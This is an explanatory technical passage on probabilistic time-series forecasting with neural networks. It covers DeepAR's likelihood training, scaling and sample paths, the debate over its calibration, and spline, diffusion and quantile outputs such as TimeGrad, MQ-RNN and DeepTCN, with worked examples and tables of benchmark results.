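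Squared error is also the customary measure. In the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Gneiting counted 32 papers that summarised forecasting performance with an average error, and 21 of them used squared error. A network trained on the measure reviewers expect will usually score better on it than one trained on another measure.

A single output number can specify the entire forecast distribution when the outcome is yes or no. For example, a network that forecasts whether a shop will sell anything tomorrow can output the probability of a sale. Lim and Zohren give the usual loss for this case, binary cross-entropy, which penalises the network for assigning low probability to what happened. For a quantity such as sales or load, however, one number does not determine the distribution.

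### Several steps ahead, from one set of weights

The gap gets worse when the forecast covers many steps. In autoregressive forecasting, the network predicts one step, takes that prediction as its next input, and repeats. For the shop that sells 0 or 10, a network trained on squared error predicts 4 and then computes the next day's forecast as if the shop had sold 4, which never happens. The result is a single smooth path. Direct forecasting avoids feeding predictions back in by predicting all future steps at once from the recorded history, but its outputs are still point forecasts. Over 30 days they add up to 120 units, and they don't show that this total has a standard deviation of at least 27.

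Training also ends with one set of weights, although other sets might fit the data about as well. The forecaster then uses that set as if it were certain, just as a latent-state model can use maximum likelihood estimates of its variances. The choice of set can make a large difference. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Integrated Perspective on Data, Metrics, and Methodology for Deep Time-Series Forecasting*, trained each of their models five times from different random starting weights. For a plain GRU network on solar power data, the average relative error was 0.594, with a standard deviation of 0.144 between runs. Training that network only once would give one forecast and show none of this variation. The spread between runs is only a rough guide to parameter uncertainty, because all five runs used the same data.

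### The same network with a different output

To get a distribution from the same encoder, the builder can add a second output. Lim and Zohren describe the usual version for continuous quantities, in which the network computes the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution from the same hidden vector h:

μ = W₁·h + b₁

σ = log(1 + exp(W₂·h + b₂)).

The second formula ensures that σ is positive. Adding σ to the network with 25 LSTM units requires 26 more weights and leaves the recurrent part unchanged. The loss must also change, because squared error depends only on μ, so training would never adjust the weights that produce σ. DeepAR is trained to maximize the likelihood, which is higher when the network assigns high probability to the observed values. Other networks use the quantile loss.

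Bai and colleagues used the same convolutional architecture, the TCN, to produce probabilities on one set of tasks and a point prediction on another, changing only the network's depth, filter size, width and output. On the music tasks, it assigned a probability to each of 88 piano keys and was scored by the negative log-likelihood of the notes that followed. On the adding task, it returned one number, scored by squared error.

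Chung, Kastner and colleagues used the same type of recurrent network, an LSTM, and changed only the form of its distribution for the next value, from a single normal distribution to a weighted mixture of several. The mixture raised the average log-likelihood from 3,539 to 7,413 on 300 hours of recorded speech and from 1,016 to 1,358 on handwriting. The output layer therefore determines whether the network gives a forecast distribution and strongly affects how well that distribution fits. But these likelihoods for speech and pen strokes do not show whether intervals for demand or load would have the right coverage.

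### Why an error margin added afterwards is weak

A common shortcut leaves the point forecaster unchanged and measures its past errors. The simplest version, described in *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), computes the standard deviation σ̂ of the errors on the training data and reports ŷ ± kσ̂ for every future value. If the errors are normal with constant variance, k = 1.5 should cover about 86 per cent of outcomes, and k = 1.645 gives a 90 per cent interval. The method adds almost no computation, but *Beyond Point Forecasts* warns that its intervals can be severely miscalibrated, especially several steps ahead.

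These intervals have the same width in every situation. Suppose the errors of an electricity forecast have a standard deviation of 1 at night and 3 in the evening, with an equal number of hours in each period. The pooled standard deviation is about 2.24, so the 90 per cent interval is the forecast plus or minus 3.68. It covers practically every night hour but only 78 per cent of evening hours. Overall coverage is 89 per cent, so anyone who checked only the average would miss the low coverage in the evening, when demand is hardest to predict.

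Using one standard deviation for every horizon causes the same problem. In the Kalman filter example, the forecast variance was 7.22 one day ahead and would be about 36 thirty days ahead, so a 90 per cent interval based on one-day errors would cover only 54 per cent of outcomes at thirty days. The forecaster can fix this by computing a separate standard deviation for each horizon, but the interval at a given horizon still has the same width whether the day is easy or hard to predict.

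The assumed distribution can also have the wrong shape, as when the normal distribution allowed negative sales for the shop. Besher and colleagues also describe a version that adds randomly drawn past errors to the forecast, which removes the assumption of normal errors. For the shop that sells either 0 or 10, adding past errors of −4 and 6 to a mean forecast of 4 correctly gives 0 and 10. However, this version draws from the same errors in every situation, so it gives a calm night the same spread as a volatile evening.

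Another weakness is that errors on the training data are usually smaller than errors on new data, because training fits some of the noise. If the estimated standard deviation is 1 and the true one is 2, a nominal 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 on each side of the forecast. That is only 0.82 true standard deviations, so the interval covers about 59 per cent of outcomes.

A model's errors on its training data can be half the size of its errors on new data. In ordinary linear regression with p coefficients, n observations and noise variance σ², the average squared error is σ²(1 − p/n) on the training data and σ²(1 + p/n) on new outcomes at the same inputs. With 60 coefficients and 100 observations, these are 0.4σ² and 1.6σ², so the standard deviation of the error is twice as large on the new outcomes. Neural networks often have more weights than there are observations, and some can reduce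 their training errors almost to zero. Blanking out channels or stopping training early limits this, so the gap varies. Errors on data held back from training give a much better estimate of forecast error, as long as the future resembles that data.

### How research split in two

Many networks return only a point forecast, even though the remedy can be as simple as a second output and a different loss, largely because of how researchers compared their models. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) traces this habit in long-horizon forecasting to Informer, a network that came with a standard set of tests. These tests ask for forecasts 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead on a few public data sets and score them by mean squared and mean absolute error, so a model gets no credit for also forecasting a distribution.

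Zhang and colleagues documented a split in forecasting research in their 2023 paper and then in a larger benchmark, *ProbTS* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2024). Some researchers designed new architectures for point forecasts over long horizons. Others developed elaborate output distributions but tested them mostly on short horizons, no longer than the data's main cycle, such as 24 hours. *ProbTS* tested models from both groups on both kinds of task.

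The 2023 paper gives detailed figures for short horizons. The table compares two point forecasters, a plain GRU network and PatchTST (an architecture designed for long horizons), with GRU NVP, a recurrent network whose output layer can represent complicated distributions. All scores are relative to the magnitude of the data, and lower is better. For the two point forecasters, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

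| Data | Plain GRU, both scores | PatchTST, both scores | GRU NVP, absolute error | GRU NVP, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.134 | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| Road traffic | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.203 | 0.161 |
| Solar power | 0.594 | 0.496 | 0.507 | 0.396 |
| Exchange rates | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.394 | 0.257 | 0.330 | 0.282 |

On electricity, traffic and solar power, GRU NVP had a lower CRPS than PatchTST although its absolute error was slightly higher. Its advantage in CRPS came entirely from forecasting a distribution. The traffic row shows this especially clearly because the plain GRU, which is also recurrent, had a smaller absolute error than GRU NVP but a worse CRPS. On exchange rates and page views, PatchTST's point forecasts were so much more accurate that it did better on both measures.

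However, the comparison puts point forecasters at a disadvantage because it scores each forecast as if it were certain, which nobody using PatchTST would claim. If forecast errors are normal, adding the right standard deviation to each point forecast divides its CRPS by √2. PatchTST would then score about 0.047 on electricity, 0.143 on traffic and 0.351 on solar power, ahead of GRU NVP on all three. These are best-case scores, since real errors are not exactly normal and a network has to learn the standard deviations. Still, the comparison is not evidence that PatchTST's architecture is unsuited to forecasting distributions.

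Zhang and colleagues found that on long horizons, the models with elaborate distributions lost much of their advantage and often did worse than point forecasters, even on CRPS. In autoregressive models, errors built up from step to step, especially when the data had a strong trend. A leading direct model ran into memory limits. Part of the problem was how the models scaled their inputs. When the researchers rescaled each input window by its own mean and standard deviation and reversed this at the output, as long-horizon point forecasters usually do, the autoregressive models improved on most data sets. On one set of electricity transformer data, GRU NVP then beat PatchTST. Autoregressive models also did well on data with strong seasonal patterns. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence is purely empirical, and it comes from a limited number of data sets.

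The split has narrowed since then but remains. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that long-horizon research still ranks models mainly by small reductions in squared and absolute error, a practice they call a "metric monoculture". Their opinion paper does not count how many studies do this. *Zeus* (2026), which presents a single pretrained model for many tasks, still reports point errors at 96 to 720 steps and takes its distribution scores from a separate benchmark, GIFT-Eval. Of GIFT-Eval's 97 forecasting tasks, 55 are short-term and 21 long-term.

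Other recent work does test distributions on long horizons. *K²VAE* (2025) followed the ProbTS setup and covered short and long horizons. *Beyond Static Uncertainty* (2026) reports CRPS up to 720 steps ahead on nine data sets, where its model did better than specialised generative models and had lower absolute errors than leading point forecasters. Studies still differ in how they score point forecasts. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a continually updated leaderboard, treats them as completely certain. *Two-stage Odd Residual Flows for Mean-Preserving Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. It gives PatchTST and three other point forecasters an output layer for a mean and a variance, so that each produces a normal distribution, then compares their CRPS with that of models designed to give distributions.

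## How does DeepAR produce a distribution, and what does it leave out?

Salinas and colleagues developed DeepAR at Amazon to forecast thousands or millions of related series, such as the sales of every product in an online shop. It is a global model, so all the series share one set of weights. The network outputs a distribution one step at a time. To forecast further ahead, the model draws a random value from the distribution, feeds it back in as if it had been observed, and repeats.

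### From the hidden vector to a distribution

Before each forecast, the network updates its hidden vector h by the recurrence in the previous section, using the latest observation and the covariates for the coming step. Salinas and colleagues used three layers of LSTM cells for this recurrence in their experiments. For Amazon's products, the covariates included the week of the year, the time since the product's first sale and a broad category such as clothing.

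For a continuous quantity such as electricity load, the output layer turns h into the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, using the two formulas from the previous section. Sales are counts. For these, Salinas and colleagues used the negative binomial distribution, which assigns probability only to whole numbers from zero upwards. Its parameters are the mean μ and a shape α, and the formula that keeps σ positive does the same for both of them. The probability of selling z units is

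P(z) = [Γ(z + 1/α) / (Γ(z + 1) Γ(1/α))] × (1/(1 + αμ))^(1/α) × (αμ/(1 + αμ))^z,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The variance is μ + αμ². A product with mean sales of 4 and α = 0.5 has variance 12 and an 11 per cent chance of selling nothing. With the same mean and α = 2, the variance is 36 and that chance is 33 per cent.

Because σ and α depend on the hidden vector, the width of the forecast can change from one step to the next. In the Kalman filter with fixed variances, an unusual sale of 60 units moved the level but left the next interval as narrow as before. DeepAR takes the 60 as an input. If volatile weeks tended to follow large surprises in the training data, the network can learn to widen its distribution after a large surprise.

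### Training on the likelihood

Training maximises the sum, over all series and time steps, of the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the network gave to the value that followed. For a normal distribution, this is the same as minimising

log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

on average. Suppose the squared error averages 4. The loss is then 2.00 if the network always outputs σ = 1, 1.19 for σ = 2 and 1.51 for σ = 4. It is lowest when the stated standard deviation matches the actual size of the errors, so training penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution. But errors on new data are usually larger than on the training data, so the σ it learned can be too small.

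The hidden vector is a fixed function of the inputs, so DeepAR can calculate this loss directly. A latent-state model has to average over all the states that could have produced the data, using the Kalman filter or an approximation to it.

Salinas and colleagues cut many overlapping windows from each series. Some windows begin before the product existed, with zeros for those early steps, so that the network learns how new products behave. When a past value is missing, such as when the product was out of stock, they replace it with a draw from the network's own distribution and leave that step out of the likelihood. This resembles how a Kalman filter skips its update when an observation is missing, but the paper reports no experiment on handling missing values this way.

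### Products that sell one unit and products that sell thousands

Amazon products' average sales differ by several orders of magnitude and roughly follow a power law, with many slow-selling products and a few very fast ones. An LSTM that uses the same weights for every product handles this range poorly because its gates and other nonlinear parts work well only for inputs of moderate size.

DeepAR therefore computes a scale factor for each series, ν = 1 + the average of its past values. It divides the inputs by ν and multiplies the output mean by ν. If one product sells 999 units a week on average and another sells 1, their scale factors are 1,000 and 2. Weekly sales of 1,500 for the first product and 3 for the second then both enter the network as 1.5. A scaled mean of 1.2 becomes a forecast of 1,200 units for the first product and 2.4 for the second.

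Sales of fast-selling products usually vary less relative to their average, so DeepAR divides the shape parameter by √ν. If the value before division is 0.5 for both products, the standard deviation is 13 per cent of the mean for the fast-selling product and 88 per cent for the slow-selling one.

DeepAR also picks training windows with probability proportional to ν, so a window from the fast product in the example is 500 times as likely to be picked as one from the slow product. If every window were equally likely, training would rarely include the fast products and the model would fit them poorly, although they matter most to the business.

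### Sample paths

Suppose a trained network has learned a simple rule that tomorrow's value is normally distributed with mean 0.9 times the last value and standard deviation 2. If the last recorded value is 10, tomorrow's distribution has mean 9 and variance 4.

To forecast the day after, the forecaster draws a value for tomorrow, say 11, and feeds it back. The next distribution has mean 9.9, and a draw from it might be 8.9. A second path might start with 6, which lowers the next mean to 5.4. Salinas and colleagues draw 200 such paths and read quantiles from them. In the toy case, the values for the second day have mean 8.1 and variance

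0.9² × 4 + 4 = 7.24.

The 4 is the new noise, and the 3.24 is what remains of the uncertainty about the day before.

Feeding back the mean of 9 instead of random draws gives a second distribution that always has mean 8.1 and variance 4. This mean is correct, but the nominal 80 per cent interval, from 5.5 to 10.7, covers only about 66 per cent of outcomes.

| Forecast | True variance | Variance when feeding back the mean | Actual coverage of the shortcut's 80% interval |
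|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| Day 2 | 7.24 | 4 | 66% |
| Day 10 | 18.5 | 4 | 45% |
| Total of days 1 and 2 | 18.44 | 8 | 60% |

The last row matters most for anyone who orders stock for several days at once. Errors carry over from day to day, as with the Kalman filter, so the forecaster has to add up the days in each path before taking quantiles. Treating the two days as independent would give the total a variance of 4 + 7.24 = 11.24, and an 80 per cent interval based on that variance would cover only 68 per cent of totals.

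### Results on car parts and Amazon sales

Salinas and colleagues tested DeepAR on monthly sales of 1,046 car parts and on weekly sales of Amazon products, using both a full set (ec) and a subset (ec-sub). For each data set, they computed the quantile loss at the 0.5 and 0.9 levels over several spans of the forecast, such as total sales in the first eight weeks. They divided each loss by that of the strongest earlier method and averaged the ratios. That method was an autoregressive count model for the car parts and, for the Amazon data, the latent-state model that Seeger, Salinas and Flunkert published in 2016.

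| Method | Car parts | ec-sub | ec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepAR | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Same type of network, negative binomial, no scaling or weighted sampling | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| Same type of network, normal distribution, simple scaling, no weighted sampling | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

DeepAR had the lowest average loss on all three datasets. The two simpler networks also output a full distribution, yet both did worse than the latent-state model on ec-sub. Putting a distribution on top of an LSTM was therefore not enough, and much of DeepAR's gain on Amazon's products came from how it handles their different sizes. On car parts, where sizes vary less, scaling and weighted sampling made little difference, and the normal distribution was clearly worse than the negative binomial. The comparison does not exactly isolate the distribution's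 effect, because the two simpler networks also differ in scaling.

On the full Amazon set, DeepAR's advantage over the latent-state model was mostly in the near future, where recent sales are most informative. For sales in the first two weeks, the loss of its median forecast was 41 per cent lower than the latent-state model's. For the twelve weeks that start three weeks after the forecast date, its loss was 1 per cent lower at the median and the same at the 0.9 quantile.

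Quantile losses don't establish calibration, but Salinas and colleagues also plotted calibration directly on ec-sub. For each percentile p, they counted the share of products whose actual sales were below the predicted p-th percentile. If the forecasts are calibrated, that share should equal p. They report that DeepAR was better calibrated overall than the latent-state model, both for a single week and for a nine-week total. However, the many weeks without sales distort such a plot at low percentiles, and intervals that are too narrow for some products could offset intervals that are too wide for others.

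Salinas and colleagues tested whether the sample paths capture how sales in different weeks move together. For each week, they kept the 200 drawn values but reassigned them at random among the paths. This left each week's distribution, and therefore the one-week calibration, unchanged. The nine-week total became less well calibrated, and its loss at the 0.9 quantile rose by 10 per cent. The links between weeks in the original paths therefore helped forecast total sales, as in the two-day total of the toy case.

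Another plot compares how uncertainty about total sales grows over the year. In the latent-state model, uncertainty grows linearly by assumption. In DeepAR, it also grows overall, but it rises further in the last quarter, when holiday shopping makes sales harder to predict, and falls again afterwards. A latent-state model could include seasonal variance too, but the modeller would have to specify it explicitly.

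### What the distribution leaves out

DeepAR's distribution covers observation noise and how that noise carries over from one step to the next. It does not include parameter uncertainty, because every sampled path uses the same trained weights. A global model shares those weights across all series, so if they underestimate a holiday peak, they may do so for thousands of products at once, and the errors add up in the warehouse's total. Forecasters can estimate parameter uncertainty by training several networks or randomly switching off parts of one, but the original method does neither.

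DeepAR samples each product's path separately, so it also misses shocks that products share, such as a heatwave or a website failure. Suppose the sales of 100 products each have a standard deviation of 10. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 100. With a correlation of only 0.1 between every pair, it is about 330. DeepAR can therefore give a good distribution for each product but a far too narrow one for their sum, even though it handles sums over time well.

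The user must also choose a family of distributions in advance. *Learning quantile function without quantile crossing for distribution free time series forecasting* (2021) calls this choice between normal, Student-t, negative binomial and others "a practical conundrum". (The Student-t distribution looks like the normal but gives more probability to extreme values.) The chosen family may fit badly, as the negative binomial does for the shop that sells 0 units with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. Without the café's calendar, the best fit by maximum likelihood has mean 4 and α of about 5.1. It gives a day without sales a probability of 55 per cent, close to the true 60. But it gives exactly ten sales only 1 per cent instead of 40, and more than ten sales, which never occur, 12 per cent. Its variance is about 85 instead of 24. More data would not help, because no negative binomial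 has two separate peaks.

Finally, DeepAR is trained with real past values as inputs, but in forecasting it takes its own samples as inputs, so an error at one step affects all later ones. Suppose the true coefficient in the toy case is 0.9 but the network has learned 0.95. Tomorrow's mean is then 9.5 instead of 9, an error of a quarter of a standard deviation, which the one-step likelihood barely penalises. By day ten the mean is 6.0 instead of 3.5, and the variance is 26 instead of 18.5.

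Salinas and colleagues looked for this problem and found no harm from it. They also tried mixing the network's own draws into training, which slowed training without a significant gain in accuracy. Their longest forecasts were 52 weeks or 24 hours ahead. Zhang and colleagues, whose tests used much longer horizons, found that errors built up in autoregressive models.

### The charge of poor calibration

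Wang, Smola and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Deep Factors for Forecasting* that neural models trained on many series "struggle in producing calibrated uncertainty estimates", and listed DeepAR among these models. Like DeepAR's developers, they worked at Amazon, and one of them, Gasthaus, had helped to develop DeepAR.

Wang and colleagues did not test the claim. They compared quantile losses at the 0.5 and 0.9 levels on four hourly data sets, with one week of training data per series, and did not report coverage. For the median, DeepAR did better than Prophet, a structural model with trend and seasonal components, on road traffic and Uber trips, but worse on electricity and taxi trips. Their own model beat DeepAR in most comparisons, but in preliminary tests a larger, tuned DeepAR did about as well.

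In *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting*, Jung, Kwak and colleagues (2020), working outside Amazon, tested forecasting models on the daily sales of 6,032 shops on an e-commerce site. The models made week-long forecasts in ten separate periods. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers tried up to 72 settings for each model. The table gives the root mean squared error of the point forecasts and the mean quantile loss at the 0.1 and 0.9 levels.

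| Model | Root mean squared error | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 72.2 | – |
| Linear regression | 73.2 | – |
| DeepAR | 76.7 | 0.132 |
| SARIMA, a classical seasonal model | 79.1 | 0.165 |
| Prophet | 82.2 | 0.194 |

The "worrying" result is in the middle column, where linear regression on past sales beat DeepAR. But DeepAR came first on quantile loss, ahead of DeepState, a latent-state hybrid, at 0.152. In this study, then, DeepAR was an unremarkable point forecaster but had the best outer quantiles, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about neural networks.

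DeepAR's quantile loss had a standard deviation of 0.026 across test periods, larger than its lead over DeepState. Jung and colleagues report the best setting for each measure separately, so DeepAR's two scores may come from different versions of the model. They also removed shops with any day of zero sales since the start of 2019, so the models were not tested on the hardest kind of series. Like Wang and colleagues, they did not measure coverage.

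DeepAR is still a common reference point. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) included it among 17 baselines, and *TimePre* (2025) calls it "a widely adopted baseline" that may struggle with long-term dependencies. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) does report DeepAR's coverage, in a benchmark of 24 model configurations on the daily electricity use of 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. The DeepAR version had a Student-t output and took 120 days of history as input. The table shows forecasts for the first seven days, with the CRPS scaled so that homes can be compared.

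| Model | Scaled CRPS | Coverage of 80% interval | Mean width, kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecaster | 0.528 | 78% | 16.7 |
| AutoETS, exponential smoothing in latent-state form | 0.543 | 82% | 18.9 |
| N-HiTS, a neural network with direct quantile outputs | 0.545 | 82% | 19.2 |
| DeepAR | 0.553 | 75% | 16.6 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 0.696 | 86% | 25.7 |

DeepAR came twelfth of 24 on the CRPS, and its intervals were somewhat too narrow. Widening them would fix the coverage but not all of the deficit in CRPS, because Chronos-2's intervals were about as wide and contained more outcomes, which suggests they were better placed. The test put DeepAR at some disadvantage. Neupane trained it once, before a test period of almost a year, but refitted AutoETS every 28 days. The 38 homes were also few for training a global model. Still, N-HiTS learned from the same homes without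 retraining, and its intervals contained slightly more than 80 per cent of outcomes, so low coverage isn't common to all neural networks.

Other neural forecasters fit Wang and colleagues' description much better. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) tested DeepNPTS, a network that builds its distribution by reweighting past values of the series. The network's 95 per cent intervals covered only 66 per cent of outcomes on average, although its quantile loss was competitive. In the worst tenth of the forecast windows, the intervals missed the outcome at every step. This serious failure is not evidence about DeepAR, which builds its distribution differently.

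That criticism is too broad for DeepAR. Its calibration was better than a latent-state model's on tens of thousands of Amazon products, but somewhat worse than exponential smoothing's on 38 homes. Being able to output a distribution did not guarantee good coverage in either case.

### Letting the network choose the shape

Several later models keep the recurrent network and replace the fixed family. Gasthaus, Benidis and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs*, have the network output the quantile function itself, which gives the τ-quantile for every level τ between 0 and 1. They build it from straight pieces joined at points called knots:

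q(τ) = γ + b₁ max(τ − d₁, 0) + b₂ max(τ − d₂, 0) + …

Here γ is the starting value, each d is the position of a knot and each b is the change in slope there. The network computes these from its hidden vector, under the constraint that the slope is never negative. Without that constraint, the 0.9 quantile could fall below the 0.8 quantile, which is impossible in a valid distribution.

Three pieces are enough to approximate the shop's demand. The curve stays at 0 up to τ = 0.59, rises to 10 by τ = 0.61 and stays there. Its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are correct, at 0 and 10, and only 2 per cent of the probability falls between the two real outcomes. The forecaster draws a sample by taking the curve's value at a random τ between 0 and 1, so 0.30 gives no sales and 0.75 gives ten. It can feed each draw back into the recurrent network to generate sample paths as before.

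Gasthaus and colleagues train the network on the CRPS instead of the likelihood, which fits the whole quantile curve at once. The curve ends at a finite value when the quantile level τ reaches 1, so the model assigns zero probability to anything larger, whereas a negative binomial gives some probability to any count, however large. Allowing the distribution a flexible shape also removes only one of the causes of wrong coverage.

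*Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) drops the straight pieces and gives the network the level τ as an input, so that it outputs whichever quantile the user requests. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) uses splines again, but with a direct network, which outputs the quantile functions for all future periods at once and so avoids feeding draws back. But separate quantile functions for Monday and Tuesday do not specify how the two days' values are related, so on their own they cannot give the distribution of the two-day total.

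### Diffusion outputs

Rasul, Seward and colleagues (2021) introduced TimeGrad in *Autoregressive Denoising Diffusion Models for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*. It also models the links between series that DeepAR leaves out. An LSTM processes all the series together, and its hidden vector guides a diffusion model, a second network that turns random noise into a plausible set of next values, one for each series.

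In training, the computer takes the true next values and mixes them with random noise:

noisy value = √a × true value + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when the value is almost all noise. If the true value after scaling is 1.0, a is 0.64 and the noise draw is −0.5, then the noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The second network receives this noisy value, the noise level and the LSTM's hidden vector, and is trained to estimate the noise draw of −0.5. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate.

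The networks in the previous section gave only a point forecast because they were trained with squared error to predict the future value. This network is also trained with squared error, but it isn't limited to a point forecast because it estimates the noise instead. To forecast, Rasul and colleagues start from pure noise and remove a little of the estimated noise in each of 100 steps, adding a small amount of fresh randomness in every step except the last. The result is one joint draw for all the series, which varies with the starting noise. They feed this draw back into the LSTM for the next time step, and repeat the whole procedure to get 100 paths.

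Rasul and colleagues tested TimeGrad on six data sets with between 8 and 2,000 series. They computed the CRPS (lower is better) for the sum of all the series, which depends on how the series move together. TimeGrad had the best score on every data set except the smallest, which had eight exchange rates. It scored 0.114 on taxi trips, compared with 0.506 for an LSTM that gave each series a separate normal distribution, and 0.044 on road traffic, compared with 0.087. Some of its leads over the strongest rival were negligible, such as 0.0206 against 0.0207 on electricity. They plotted prediction intervals for six traffic series but did not report how often the intervals contained the actual values, so we don't know how well calibrated the intervals were.

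TimeGrad is also slower to forecast with than DeepAR. To forecast 24 hours ahead, DeepAR needs 24 passes through its network per path. TimeGrad needs another 2,400 passes through its denoising network, because it runs 100 noise steps for each hour. On the electricity data, Rasul and colleagues could train the model with about ten noise steps instead of 100 without losing much accuracy. But TimeGrad still forecasts one time step at a time, so errors accumulate and sampling becomes inefficient over long horizons, according to *Effective Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Fourier Adaptive Noise-Separated Diffusion* (2025). Some later diffusion models, such as CSDI, therefore generate the whole forecast window at once.

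## How can a temporal convolutional network output a distribution?

A temporal convolutional network (TCN), like a recurrent network, can forecast a distribution if its builder changes the output layer and the loss. The best-known example, DeepTCN, also forecasts directly, meaning that it outputs the distributions for all future steps at once and never feeds its own draws back. As a result, it does not model how one day's error relates to the next day's, which matters to anyone who needs the distribution of a weekly total.

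### Quantiles for every future week

The direct quantile approach comes from *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues at Amazon, 2017). The network outputs a few quantiles for each future week, without assuming a family of distributions or drawing samples. Training minimises the sum of the quantile losses over all weeks and levels. With 52 weeks and the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, each forecast consists of 156 numbers.

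An LSTM encoder turns the history into a hidden vector. A small feed-forward network combines this vector with the known future covariates and computes one vector for each future week, plus one that all the weeks share. A second small network computes each week's quantiles from that week's vector, the shared vector and that week's covariates. The forecast can therefore depend on how far ahead a week is and can jump in a week with a planned promotion.

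Wen and colleagues also trained the network to make a full forecast from every week of a series in a single pass, instead of cutting windows out of the series. A product with 200 weeks of records contributes about 200 forecasts for little more computation than one. Without this change, training was less stable and the forecasts were worse.

Wen and colleagues tested the recurrent network on the weekly demand for about 60,000 Amazon products. One variant kept the architecture but output a normal distribution for the logarithm of demand. Its 80 per cent intervals were almost twice as wide on average as the original network's, and its quantiles were slightly biased. The most accurate variant replaced the LSTM with dilated convolutions, although the researchers warn that its settings were matched less closely to those of the other variants. They also ran the recurrent network on two tasks from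 a 2014 energy forecasting competition, and it would have won both. Its average quantile loss was 2.63 against the winner's 2.72 for electricity prices, but its lead for load was negligible, at 7.43 against 7.45.

### How DeepTCN works

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Temporal Convolutional Neural Network*, introduced DeepTCN, a global model with a convolutional encoder. Much like the standard TCN, the encoder stacks residual blocks, each with two dilated convolutions. For hourly road traffic, they used seven blocks with dilations 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 20 and 32. With filters of size 2, these blocks cover 167 hours, almost the full week of history that the network receives.

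The decoder adds what is known about the future. For the day ω steps ahead, with covariates x, it computes

δ(ω) = R(x(ω)) + h,

where h is the encoder's summary of the history and R is a small two-layer network. R can learn, for example, how much a promotion or a holiday changes sales. An output layer then turns δ into the forecast for that day. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of this layer. DeepTCN-Gaussian outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution and learns by maximum likelihood. DeepTCN-Quantile outputs the 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles and learns from the quantile loss.

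The summary h is the same for every future day, so only the covariates distinguish one day from another. In the published formula, two Mondays with identical covariates get identical distributions, even if they are three weeks apart. Covariates such as the day of the month can separate them, but the intervals don't have to widen with the horizon, as they do in a local-level model. Chen and colleagues count this as a strength because the network can learn from the data which days have high uncertainty, but they illustrate this with only three example series.

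### Results at JD.com and on public data

The main test used daily data from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, with 50,000 series of regional demand for electronics and 1,450 series of parcels shipped from warehouses. The network took 31 days of data as input and forecast the next 31. One test month was November 2018, which includes China's largest shopping festival, on 11 November. The test compared the network with the two models JD.com was using at the time: SARIMA, the classical seasonal model, and LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each cell gives the quantile loss at the 0.5 and 0.9 levels, divided by the total of the actual values.

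| Test | SARIMA | LightGBM | DeepTCN-Gaussian | DeepTCN-Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, October | 0.377 / 0.313 | 0.366 / 0.303 | 0.349 / 0.294 | 0.328 / 0.264 |
| Demand, November | 0.385 / 0.482 | 0.392 / 0.494 | 0.360 / 0.436 | 0.349 / 0.350 |
| Shipments, October | 0.154 / 0.098 | 0.144 / 0.087 | 0.094 / 0.052 | 0.087 / 0.050 |
| Shipments, November | 0.199 / 0.158 | 0.205 / 0.136 | 0.163 / 0.109 | 0.124 / 0.080 |

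Both versions of DeepTCN beat both of JD.com's models throughout. The two versions differed most on shipments in the festival month, where the quantile version's loss at the 0.9 level was 27 per cent lower than the Gaussian version's. For demand in the same month, it was 20 per cent lower. A normal distribution is symmetric, so it can extend far enough above its mean to cover a sales spike only by extending equally far below it.

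Chen and colleagues also used three public data sets: the electricity use of 370 customers, the occupancy of 963 motorway lanes and the monthly demand for 1,046 car parts.

| Model | Electricity | Road traffic | Car parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, exponential smoothing | 0.100 / 0.050 | 0.360 / 0.325 | 0.820 / 0.505 |
| DeepAR with a Student-t output | 0.068 / 0.033 | 0.117 / 0.090 | 0.636 / 0.543 |
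| DeepState, a latent-state hybrid | 0.043 / 0.025 | 0.084 / 0.058 | 0.735 / 0.467 |
| DeepTCN-Gaussian | 0.062 / 0.039 | 0.071 / 0.049 | 0.623 / 0.465 |
| DeepTCN-Quantile | 0.057 / 0.029 | 0.058 / 0.040 | 0.533 / 0.462 |

DeepState was clearly ahead on electricity and DeepTCN-Quantile on traffic. On car parts, DeepTCN-Quantile had a large lead at the median but almost none at the 0.9 quantile.

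Across the two tables, the quantile version beat the Gaussian one in all 14 comparisons, but the test favoured it. The quantile version trained on exactly the two levels that the test scored, while the Gaussian version had to fit a whole distribution. A normal distribution is also a poor choice for counts. Chen and colleagues suggest a negative binomial output for slow-selling products but report no results for it.

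The comparison with other models has a more serious flaw. Chen and colleagues scored DeepTCN on the test data after each pass through the training data and kept the version that scored best, which makes its results look better than they would be on new data. They also did not report coverage.

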